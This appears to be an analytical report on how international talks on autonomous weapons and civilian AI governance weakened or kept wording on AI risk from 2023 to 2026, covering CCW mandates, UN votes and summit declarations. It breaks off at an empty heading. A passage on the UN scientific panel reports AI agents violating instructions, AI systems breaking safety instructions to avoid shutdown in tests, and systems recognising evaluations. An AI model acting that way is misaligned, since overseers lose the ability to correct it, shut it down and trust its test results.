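The restriction on targets was a real safeguard. The ICRC wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus may be a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, so a weapon that chooses its own moment to strike could hit the bus after they have left.

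But the July draft was stronger on predictability. According to the *CCW Report* by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, some participants complained in January that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The July draft covered all three. Consensus may have helped, since delegations could point to wording that everyone had already accepted. In March, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

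The group adopted its report on 4 September. The clearest documented change in the last months of drafting was to the definition of an autonomous weapon. A June draft referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted report describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".

The chair explained the change by saying that the new words conveyed the same meaning but avoided "terminology that may be understood differently by different delegations", according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! blog post by the lawyer Aurel Sari.

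Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The station was not part of the weapon under the old wording, but it might be under the new one, and governments might then have to review its legality as if it were a weapon. Here the vaguer phrase made the definition broader, which opponents of regulation presumably would not want.

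The adopted definition also covers systems that engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Taken alone, these words are narrower than the December draft, which specified that a system still counted if someone used it only to injure people or destroy objects.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report as a whole did not reflect all the progress the group had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) called it "heavily watered-down" and blamed the two countries. Løvold covers the talks in the newsletter Spoiler Alert and openly criticizes the consensus rule.

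Some governments accepted the report but limited how they interpreted it. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said it understood the references to human control and judgement to set no new legal standard. It also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference, which met from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November, then had to decide what to do with the report. In October, a group of seven countries not led by any major military power (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, which is a treaty attached to the CCW, within 2027, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*.

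Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, with 30 days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended "discussions" and voluntary guidelines.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported a dispute over observers' rights on the first day of the conference, and Løvold reported that Russia blocked the agenda. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). By Løvold's account, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal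 early in the week.

The table follows the mandate from that proposal to the adopted text, using Løvold's report of the closing days.

| Time | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a "draft protocol", to be ready by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments", all in square brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
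| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate"; "prohibitions and restrictions" is gone |
| Saturday, just before 5:00 | Talks end with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

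The phrase Guterres had asked for was therefore one of the last to be removed. Løvold reports that Russia objected to it and to the word "negotiate", and that the head of its delegation said the delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Good arguments can do little to persuade a delegation without such instructions, at least overnight.

The final meetings were closed, so these details rest largely on one journalist who dislikes the consensus rule. Other reports agree on the result. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian, gives the time and the final wording and also attributes the outcome to Russian objections. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the parties put off deciding whether the text would be binding until the group finishes writing it.

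One of the bracketed alternatives, "consider and formulate," repeated the 2023 instructions, so the delegations that proposed it were offering language already agreed, which would have meant another round of the same work. "Elaborate" goes a little further, because the group had previously been writing the "elements" of an instrument and will now write the instrument itself.

That partly supports the defence of the outcome by the Swiss government, which presided over the conference. Its foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ministry was comparing the result with 2023, while the campaigners who called it a failure were comparing it with the October proposal.

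One likely reason the majority conceded so much is that the expert group's mandate ended in 2026. Without a new one, the CCW's talks would have stopped, which would have hurt supporters of a treaty far more than Russia. States accepted a mandate that did not aim at a protocol, even though Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had advised them to reject any such mandate.

### What the General Assembly voted for

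The Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first two figures below are from votes of the full Assembly, and the last two are from its First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | In favour | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| December 2024 | 166 | Informal consultations in New York |
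| November 2025 | 156 | Complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| October 2026 | 163 | "Advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The requests grew stronger each year. The 2025 wording comes from Stop Killer Robots (2025) and the 2026 wording from Løvold, who reported that five countries (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) voted against and nine abstained.

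These resolutions state risks that the CCW's draft rules mostly omit. In the 2023 resolution, the Assembly expressed concern that autonomous weapons could start an arms race, lower the threshold for conflict and spread to armed groups. In 2024 it added concerns about miscalculation, escalation and the worsening of humanitarian crises.

But these general statements of hazard blame no country, give no probabilities and impose no burdens, so under the theory they might well have been adopted by consensus too. The vote mattered more for the request to negotiate, which Russia and the United States opposed in both places but could block only in Geneva.

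A comparison on four points gives neither forum a clear lead.

| Point | General Assembly, by vote | CCW, by consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Arms race, lower threshold for conflict, escalation, proliferation | Bias and unintended engagements, as things to prevent |
| Human control | In 2023, the role of humans in the use of force as a topic for a report | A list of measures in the draft elements, such as limits on targets, duration and area |
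| Obligations | No rules on weapons; a call for negotiations | Draft prohibitions, in an instrument of undecided legal force |
| Deadline | No date in the 2026 call | Work scheduled for 2027 and 2028 |

The text that states could vote on had stronger wording on hazards and the next step, while the text that needed consensus was more specific about what soldiers and weapon designers would have to do. Much of that difference comes from the purpose of each text rather than the decision rule, since a resolution of a few pages would not contain a test procedure for targeting software.

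#### Votes to spare

The sponsors of the 2026 resolution could have asked for more. A committee of the Assembly decides by simple majority, so the text would still have passed, by 85 votes to 83, if 78 of its 163 supporters had voted against it. Yet the sponsors asked for negotiations on "an instrument", the same flexible word that replaced "protocol" in Geneva three weeks later.

The sponsors presumably wanted a large majority more than a precise demand, since the weight of a non-binding resolution depends on how many states support it. Sponsors with that goal will weaken a text even when no state can veto it, much as some drafters write a cautious zero draft to avoid trouble later.

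The year's bluntest warning came from two people who needed no government's approval. In August, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). Both also advocate a treaty, so the lack of negotiation only partly explains their tone.

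### Are the votes cheap?

A General Assembly resolution on weapons is a recommendation. A government can vote for it to please its public or its allies and then do nothing, and the main military powers can ignore it. If governments voted this way, 163 votes would be weak evidence of what they would accept in a binding text.

Of the 177 states that took part in the vote, 163 (92%) were in favor. At the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to Jurist. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up 77% of its membership. Support therefore looks thinner for binding law, although the two groups of states differ and some of the drop may come from parties that stayed silent.

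However, the decision rule also mattered in November, because the 98 were more than two thirds of the CCW's parties (86). If the conference could have held a fallback vote, as the Codex Commission did on zilpaterol, supporters of a binding instrument would probably have had enough votes to pass the October proposal, or at least to refuse the concessions they made overnight. This comparison is stronger evidence than the one between Geneva and New York, because it involves the same states, the same week and the same text. But it assumes that states merely "open to" a treaty would have voted for one over American and Russian objections.

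Voting also allows a text to pass after a government withdraws its support. The Assembly has a separate series of resolutions on military uses of AI in general. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for one in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. The 2025 resolution passed anyway. Under consensus, the American change of policy could have ended the series.

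The vote also showed who was opposed. Anyone can look up the five states that voted no in October, but the public knows who removed "prohibitions and restrictions" mainly because delegates talked to a reporter.

### The case for keeping the veto

Russia and the United States give different reasons for resisting a treaty mandate. Russia argues that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. In November it also cited a paper it submitted in 2024, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and do so by consensus.

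The United States prefers voluntary norms and, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), largely wants states to impose their own controls. When it voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI, its delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Creutz (2026) judges that military advantage and great-power status appear to be the strongest motives.

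Whatever these countries' motives, there is a serious argument for keeping them in. The states most likely to build and use autonomous weapons would stay outside a treaty they disliked. Those that joined might have no such weapons, or might now face a better-armed enemy. On this view, a weak text that Russia and the United States accept is better than a strong one they reject, because only the weak one can change what they do.

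The argument has two problems. First, the weak text does not constrain them either. The November mandate commits them to two more years of talks, and either of them can block the result. Second, a protocol adopted by vote would not bind Russia against its will, because CCW protocols bind only the states that consent to them. The veto protects Russia from having a rule that others could cite against it. Some governments fought the publication of Codex limits for the same reason, though they were free to ignore them.

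Earlier weapons treaties suggest that a rule without the great powers protects some people, but does least for those in wars that non-members fight or supply. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. But Russia has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine, and the United States has sent cluster munitions there.

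Consensus has also produced commitments that a vote could not. In 2019 CCW parties, including Russia and the United States, agreed on guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions about these weapons. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* cites those principles and argues that governments have framed the debate too narrowly as a choice between a treaty and no treaty. Russia and the United States also did not block the expert group's report in September 2026. Other governments can quote these texts back to the two countries, which they cannot usefully do with a resolution that both voted against.

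Treaty supporters have one more option inside the CCW. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties, meaning 65, call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate. But adopting a protocol takes consensus, so Russia could block it even if supporters opened negotiations without Russia's agreement.

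## What do multilateral AI texts say about risk?

Outside the talks on autonomous weapons, governments have also written about the risks of AI, mostly in texts about civilian uses. The UN General Assembly has adopted three of these texts by consensus. Summits have produced declarations that represent only the states that choose to endorse them. Expert groups have written reports that no government had to approve.

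### Who adopted each text

In March 2024 the United States introduced a draft General Assembly resolution on AI, co-sponsored by 54 other governments. *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024) is mainly about using AI for economic and social development. According to the Assembly's records, it passed without a vote. That September the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles and commitments on digital technology, as an annex to the Pact for the Future.

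In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The first summit on AI safety took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined the following October. Further summits took place in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026.

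The United States did not sign the Paris statement, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes. The United Kingdom, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, also declined. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which the AI Impact Summit (2026) published with the names of 87 countries, the European Union and IFAD, the UN's fund for agricultural development. The list includes China, Russia and Iran. Of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on it.

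Governments discuss military AI at a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the outcome document, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The United States had endorsed the previous summit's document but did not sign this one, and China signed neither document.

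More states joined later. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 by the end of February, compared with more than 50 for the 2023 document and more than 60 for the 2024 one. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, not including Russia, India or Israel.

The two main expert texts are the preliminary report of the UN's new scientific panel, published in July 2026, and the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and had its second edition published in February 2026. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

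### A comparison of eight texts

In the table, "yes" means only that a text mentions the subject, however briefly. The Paris row is based on a draft dated 30 January 2025, which Transformer's *Leaked* printed in full. The Compact row combines the adopted wording with the July draft.

| Text | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Misuse | Who is responsible | Figures on AI | What governments agreed to do |
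|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By consensus** | | | | | | |
| General Assembly resolution, 2024 | No | No | Yes | "Malicious actors", not identified | None | Encourage safeguards; stop using some systems |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | No, but "new risks for humanity" | No | Yes, to manipulate information | Companies asked to counter some harms | None | Set up a panel and a dialogue |
| Resolution 79/325, 2025 | No | No | No | No | None | Start the panel and the dialogue |
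| **Opt-in** | | | | | | |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developers of the most advanced AI | None | Cooperate, and act "as appropriate" |
| Paris draft, 2025 | No | No | No | No | None | Study effects on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, 2026 | No | No | No | No | None | Nothing specific |
| A Coruña, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | States and individuals | None | Nothing binding; a list of voluntary steps |
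| **By experts** | | | | | | |
| UN panel, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Criminals; companies that test their own models | Many | Not applicable |

None of the seven texts by governments gives a figure for any risk from AI, and none of the three General Assembly texts mentions loss of control.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In the Bletchley declaration, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. They said it could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might not do what people want. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said they were uncertain because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

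The declaration also gave companies and others that develop unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, for example by testing them. The governments' own promises were looser. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and noted that their approaches might differ with national circumstances.

At Seoul, governments agreed on the more specific task of identifying thresholds at which the risk from an advanced model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", according to the passage Transformer quotes. They hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, considers Seoul's main result to be a commitment to a network of AI safety institutes in ten countries and the European Union.

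The leaked Paris draft did not mention the thresholds. It commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but its only direct statement about risk was a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". It also proposed observatories to study AI's effects on energy and employment. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit, called the energy observatory an "important step forward". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, thought the draft contained little except platitudes.

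The New Delhi declaration contains none of the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". One sentence in it closely resembles a sentence from Bletchley:

| | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What governments should understand better | "these potential risks" and ways to address them | "the potential security aspects" |
| How much it matters | "especially urgent" | "remains important" |

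Both sentences use the phrase "deepening our understanding", so the later drafters may have worked from the earlier text, although the phrase is common. In New Delhi, governments also recognised "the importance of security in AI systems", which could cover some of the hazards named at Bletchley, such as cyberattacks. But a reader of the New Delhi text alone could not tell what the security was meant to protect against.

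The word "risk", including plurals and compounds, appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration, once in the Paris draft and never in the New Delhi declaration. The Bletchley text is longer than the other two, but not nearly long enough to explain the difference.

The New Delhi text is mostly about access to AI, skills, scientific research and energy use. Governments "take note of" or "recognize" the specific projects it mentions, nearly all of which are explicitly voluntary. The text supports "industry-led voluntary measures" for security, whereas the Bletchley declaration called for safety testing and for more transparency from companies.

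### Risk in the General Assembly's texts

The Assembly's 2024 resolution warns that the "improper or malicious" design or use of AI could widen inequality, lead to discrimination, undermine reliable information and violate privacy and other human rights. It says such design or use could also make accidents more likely and worsen threats from malicious actors.

The list covers more kinds of everyday harm than the Bletchley declaration does, but it attributes them to AI that people have designed or used badly. It omits harm from systems whose developers took proper care, which the Bletchley declaration includes under "unintended" issues of control.

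The American delegate who introduced the resolution noted the "many existential challenges" posed by AI, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The word "existential" does not appear in the resolution.

The resolution calls on all states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Neither Bletchley nor New Delhi contains a similar request to stop using something. The request is not binding and does not identify any such system, and the resolution applies only to non-military AI.

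Resolution 79/325 has a narrower purpose and names no hazards. The new panel is to assess research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI and produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The Global Dialogue ends only with a chair's summary. Oweke expects a review of the Global Digital Compact between October 2027 and August 2028 and thinks governments could use it to add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue.

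### Military AI at A Coruña

The A Coruña document contains several warnings missing from the civilian texts. REAIM (2026) lists "miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation" among the possible risks of military AI. Governments also agreed to consider the dangers of emergent behaviour (abilities or actions that nobody planned or expected) and of attempts by terrorist groups to tamper with data.

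The document also refers to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and to superintelligence, which would far surpass them. It says governments should anticipate advances that "may outpace assurance methods", the tests and checks that show whether a system is reliable. It does not describe what might happen if advances did outpace these methods.

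It recognises in general terms that "States and individuals (rather than machines and algorithms)" bear legal and ethical responsibility, without saying that any state or company has done something wrong.

The document lists benefits, such as better protection of civilians and fewer soldiers in danger, before discussing risks. Its recommendations are voluntary and often qualified by "where appropriate" or "consistent with national security". RSIS notes that the document leaves out three of the five core recommendations in a report by the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body linked to the summits.

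### What the experts wrote

Four and a half months after the New Delhi summit, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between AI's fast-improving abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel's 40 members include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and India, but they serve in a personal capacity, and none had to endorse every point.

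The word "may" makes this a cautious statement, and the panel's summary gives no probability. Its warning is still more informative than the governments' texts because it explains how catastrophe could come about and offers evidence:

- Advanced systems could let people with little expertise carry out fraud, cyberattacks or misuse of biotechnology.
- Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI "are lacking".
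- There is growing evidence that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, already violate instructions.
- In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
- Leading systems are becoming better at recognising when someone is testing them, which could make the tests misleading.

At Bletchley, governments mentioned control as a possible problem but gave no example. By 2026 the panel could cite behaviour that researchers had observed, although most of its examples come from tests and do not show that a catastrophe is likely.

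The panel is also more direct about companies. It reports that developers largely design the tests of their own models and choose which results to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It names ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA as examples of suppliers with at least 80% of the world market at their step in producing advanced AI chips, but does not accuse them of causing harm.

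Many of the panel's figures concern how fast AI is improving and who controls it. The length of some software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months, according to one study the panel cites. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. The best score on the FrontierMath test rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

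The panel reports conflicting evidence where it exists. For example, young American workers in occupations exposed to AI have had a relative fall in employment of about 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

The co-chairs spoke more strongly in the press release than the panel did in its report. Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", according to the UN (2026). Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, said the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. They were speaking for themselves, not for the other 38 members.

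The International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It treats loss of control as a possible malfunction and reports that experts disagree about how likely it is. Its second edition came out in the same month as the New Delhi declaration.

### What changed between drafts

#### The Global Digital Compact

The UN's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) began as a zero draft dated 1 April, followed by versions in May, June and July. The table compares the zero draft with the 26 June version and *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July.

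| Subject | Zero draft, April | June draft | July draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by the scientific panel | Every six months, with "early warning" if necessary | Every year; no early warning | No frequency; no early warning |
| Safety standards and risk management | Harmonise them internationally | Make them interoperable | Share best practices on governing AI |
| Manipulated information | Creates "risks for international peace and security" | Can "amplify" those risks | No mention of peace and security |
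| Effects of digital technology on jobs and the environment, in the section on AI | Not mentioned | Address negative impacts | Address negative impacts |
| Money for AI in developing countries | A fund with a target of $100 million | A fund with no amount | "Innovative financing options" |

Several of these changes made the text less specific. Later drafts dropped the panel's duty to give early warning. They also dropped the amount of the fund, and then the fund itself. The zero draft had invited government AI safety institutes to the new dialogue and mentioned standards developed through the AI safety summits, but both references were gone by June. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* reports that the panel also lost its role in developing common methods of assessing AI.

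Other changes went the opposite way. The June draft added references to negative effects on employment and the environment, and it called on governments to assess the "opportunities and risks" of AI, where the zero draft had mentioned only its "potential impact". The July draft still called for technical standards that uphold safety.

The general warning changed little between the April draft and the adopted text. The April draft recognised "new risks for humanity, some of which are yet unknown" in its section on AI. The UN's *GDC rev.1*, from May, moved the sentence to the opening and changed the ending to "not yet fully known". The adopted version of the UN's *Global Digital Compact* has the same wording.

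The promise that followed became looser. Governments were at first "committed to anticipate and mitigate risks". In May they recognised a "shared responsibility" to do so, and from June only "the need to identify and mitigate risks". But the June draft added a need for human oversight of technology, which the adopted text kept.

The July draft went out under a silence procedure due to end on 16 July. Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), a statement by campaign groups, reports that member states broke the silence. But the panel's mandate hardly changed afterward. The adopted version, in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, still calls for "impact, risk and opportunity assessments" and sets no schedule.

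A year later, resolution 79/325 restored the annual report, let the panel issue shorter briefs on particular subjects, and provided for up to two updates a year to the Assembly. It did not restore the words "early warning", but nothing in the mandate prevents the panel from warning governments, as its first report showed.

#### The exclusion of military AI

Successive drafts of resolution 79/325 became more explicit about excluding military AI from the panel's scope. The second revision only described the Compact's commitments as belonging to the non-military domain. The third excluded military AI from the resolution itself. The fourth, which the UN General Assembly received in July 2025, also limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to non-military AI, and the resolution kept that wording.

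The panel can therefore warn about criminals who use AI to attack computer systems, but its mandate does not cover armies that do the same. Governments left that subject to other forums, including the talks on autonomous weapons and the REAIM summits.

#### The New Delhi declaration

The last changes to the New Delhi declaration were trivial. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft circulated on 10 February, nine days before the declaration's date. The final version corrects "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", changes "centered" to "centred", adds a comma, and removes a blank space for the number of countries. The Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), sent out on 13 February, has the same wording as the 10 February draft.

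The draft of 10 February already lacked the words "risk", "harm" and "safety". It was marked "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, but none appears to be public. If governments deleted a warning about AI, they did so before that date, but it is equally possible that the first draft never contained one.

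## Is the weakening of AI risk language predictable?

The theory predicts that when any government can block a text, blame, numbers and sentences that would burden a government will disappear first. General warnings should survive, qualifiers should accumulate, and drafters should reuse agreed language. The UN's texts on AI fit some of these predictions. The summit declarations are harder to explain this way, because no government could veto them.

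### What the UN drafts bear out

Resolution 79/325, which set up the UN's scientific panel on AI and the annual Global Dialogue in 2025, has the most complete set of drafts. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks as co-facilitators. They began with the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a summary of what delegations and others had suggested. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reprinted the zero draft with comments. CADE, a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy, summarises the first revision in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The later revisions are all titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (United Nations, 2025).

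| Version (2025) | What the panel would do | What governments would do about AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Assess opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks; offer "early warnings" | Produce non-binding outputs |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Assess opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts; identify "model biases" | Hold a dialogue, with a summary by its co-chairs |
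| First revision, 15 May | Synthesise existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts | Meet twice a year as a "Plenary on AI" |
| Second revision, 4 June | The same, in a "non-prescriptive" report | Add a chapter to the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | The same | Adopt a resolution |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same | Negotiate a declaration |
| Adopted text, 26 August | The same | Hold consultations on "common understandings" |

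The prediction about cost fits the evidence best. Negotiators dropped the panel's "early warning" role from the Compact in 2024. The role returned in the elements paper but was gone 19 days later, before delegations had a draft to amend. Delegations had discussed the paper on 14 March, so either someone objected then or the co-facilitators expected an objection.

Governments also weakened the follow-up late in the talks. In a letter, the co-facilitators put the fourth revision under a silence procedure that ended the next day (United Nations, 2025). The adopted text differs from that draft, so the talks must have continued. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* calls replacing the declaration the most significant late change and reports that the earlier plan for a resolution was contentious. But the follow-up had become stronger between the second and third revisions,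 so the drafts do not show steady weakening.

As predicted, general words stayed in the text. Every version of the panel's task included the word "risks", just as "new risks for humanity" had stayed in the Compact.

Drafters reused agreed language. The first subject on the Dialogue's list, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, repeats words from the title of the Assembly's 2024 resolution and did not change after the second revision. Reuse can help people who want stronger protection. Global Partners Digital (2024), a human rights group, asked negotiators to build the Compact on the 2024 resolution. But Digital Watch's *Revision 1 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* describes a 2025 draft on the information society in which wording from the Compact replaced an explicit mention of internet shutdowns.

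The evidence on qualifiers is mixed. The second revision of the United Nations text added the word "non-prescriptive", and it stayed. The zero draft required candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest. The second revision only encouraged disclosure, but the third revision required it again, and the adopted text kept the requirement.

Another common way to soften a warning is to mention a benefit alongside it. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that agreed texts on AI routinely pair opportunities with risks. This pairing is not a sign that some government threatened a veto, since the Bletchley declaration praised AI's "enormous global opportunities" and still warned of catastrophe.

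The predictions about blame and numbers cannot be tested on the available drafts. None of them contained a figure for a risk or a statement blaming a named company or country for a harm, so there was nothing to delete. The nearest case is "model biases", which could reflect badly on developers. ICC asked what the phrase meant and suggested "other challenges and proposed solutions". The phrase was dropped, but so was "capabilities", which ICC had wanted to keep.

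### What governments objected to

Most of the recorded objections had little to do with AI's dangers. In the Compact talks, China, Russia and the United States rejected a draft, according to the news outlet Devex. A later draft went out under a silence procedure in late August 2024, and several governments objected within two days. *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), published by DENIC, the registry for Germany's internet domain, lists India, Eritrea, Iran and Russia as objectors. Their main complaints were about human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns.

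Surasky (2024) gives a different list of objecting countries and reports two more requests. The objectors wanted previously accepted wording on technology companies' respect for national laws, and an explicit ban on "unilateral coercive measures" (sanctions) in digital cooperation.

The early-warning role was dropped from the Compact two months before these objections, so its opponents did not need to break silence in August. The public record does not identify them.

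#### A negotiator's account

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries and later joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on a full set of principles to guide the panel and "adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency".

Developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative influence over the panel and a larger role in nominating its members, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, though four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones.

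The vagueness Oweke describes is in the panel's procedures rather than in its descriptions of hazards. Governments never decided how the panel should write or approve its reports, so its members had to decide this themselves. At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of governments sets the rules and approves the summaries. The governments' failure to agree on procedures therefore helped the panel publish its warning about "catastrophic outcomes" in July 2026 without any government's approval.

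Oweke represented one side in the talks, the Group of 77 and China, but others' accounts are consistent with Oweke's. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that the bloc could not support the second revision. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Group of 77 (2025) said it had shown "considerable flexibility" and had wanted "a clear outcome for the dialogue". The group therefore probably did not oppose the declaration, though individual members may have.

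#### The vote on the panel's members

The United States could have stopped the consensus on resolution 79/325 but did not. That same morning, it called a vote on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The US position on the panel had hardened by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed its members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and asked for a vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. If the appointments had required consensus, the US objection could have left the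 panel without members and prevented its July report.

### Rival explanations for the summits

Three facts about the summits do not fit the idea that vetoes weakened the language. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which contains the strongest warning in any civilian text the governments issued. The New Delhi declaration does not mention risk, although it represents only the states that chose to endorse it. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement, and the other governments issued it without them.

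Differences in how strong a warning each country would accept do not explain the contrast either, since 26 of the 28 countries that endorsed Bletchley also endorsed New Delhi. A government that will accept strong words will usually accept mild ones, so its signature on a mild text does not show how strong a warning it would have accepted.

The veto theory could still partly hold if a host wants as many signatures as possible, because the host may then treat each reluctant government as though it had a veto. The sponsors of the resolutions on autonomous weapons seem to have moderated their demands in a similar way to win more votes. This could explain the New Delhi statement, but it fits the Paris one badly. The leaked Paris draft was already thin on risk ten days into the new American administration, and the United States still refused to sign.

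#### The host's agenda

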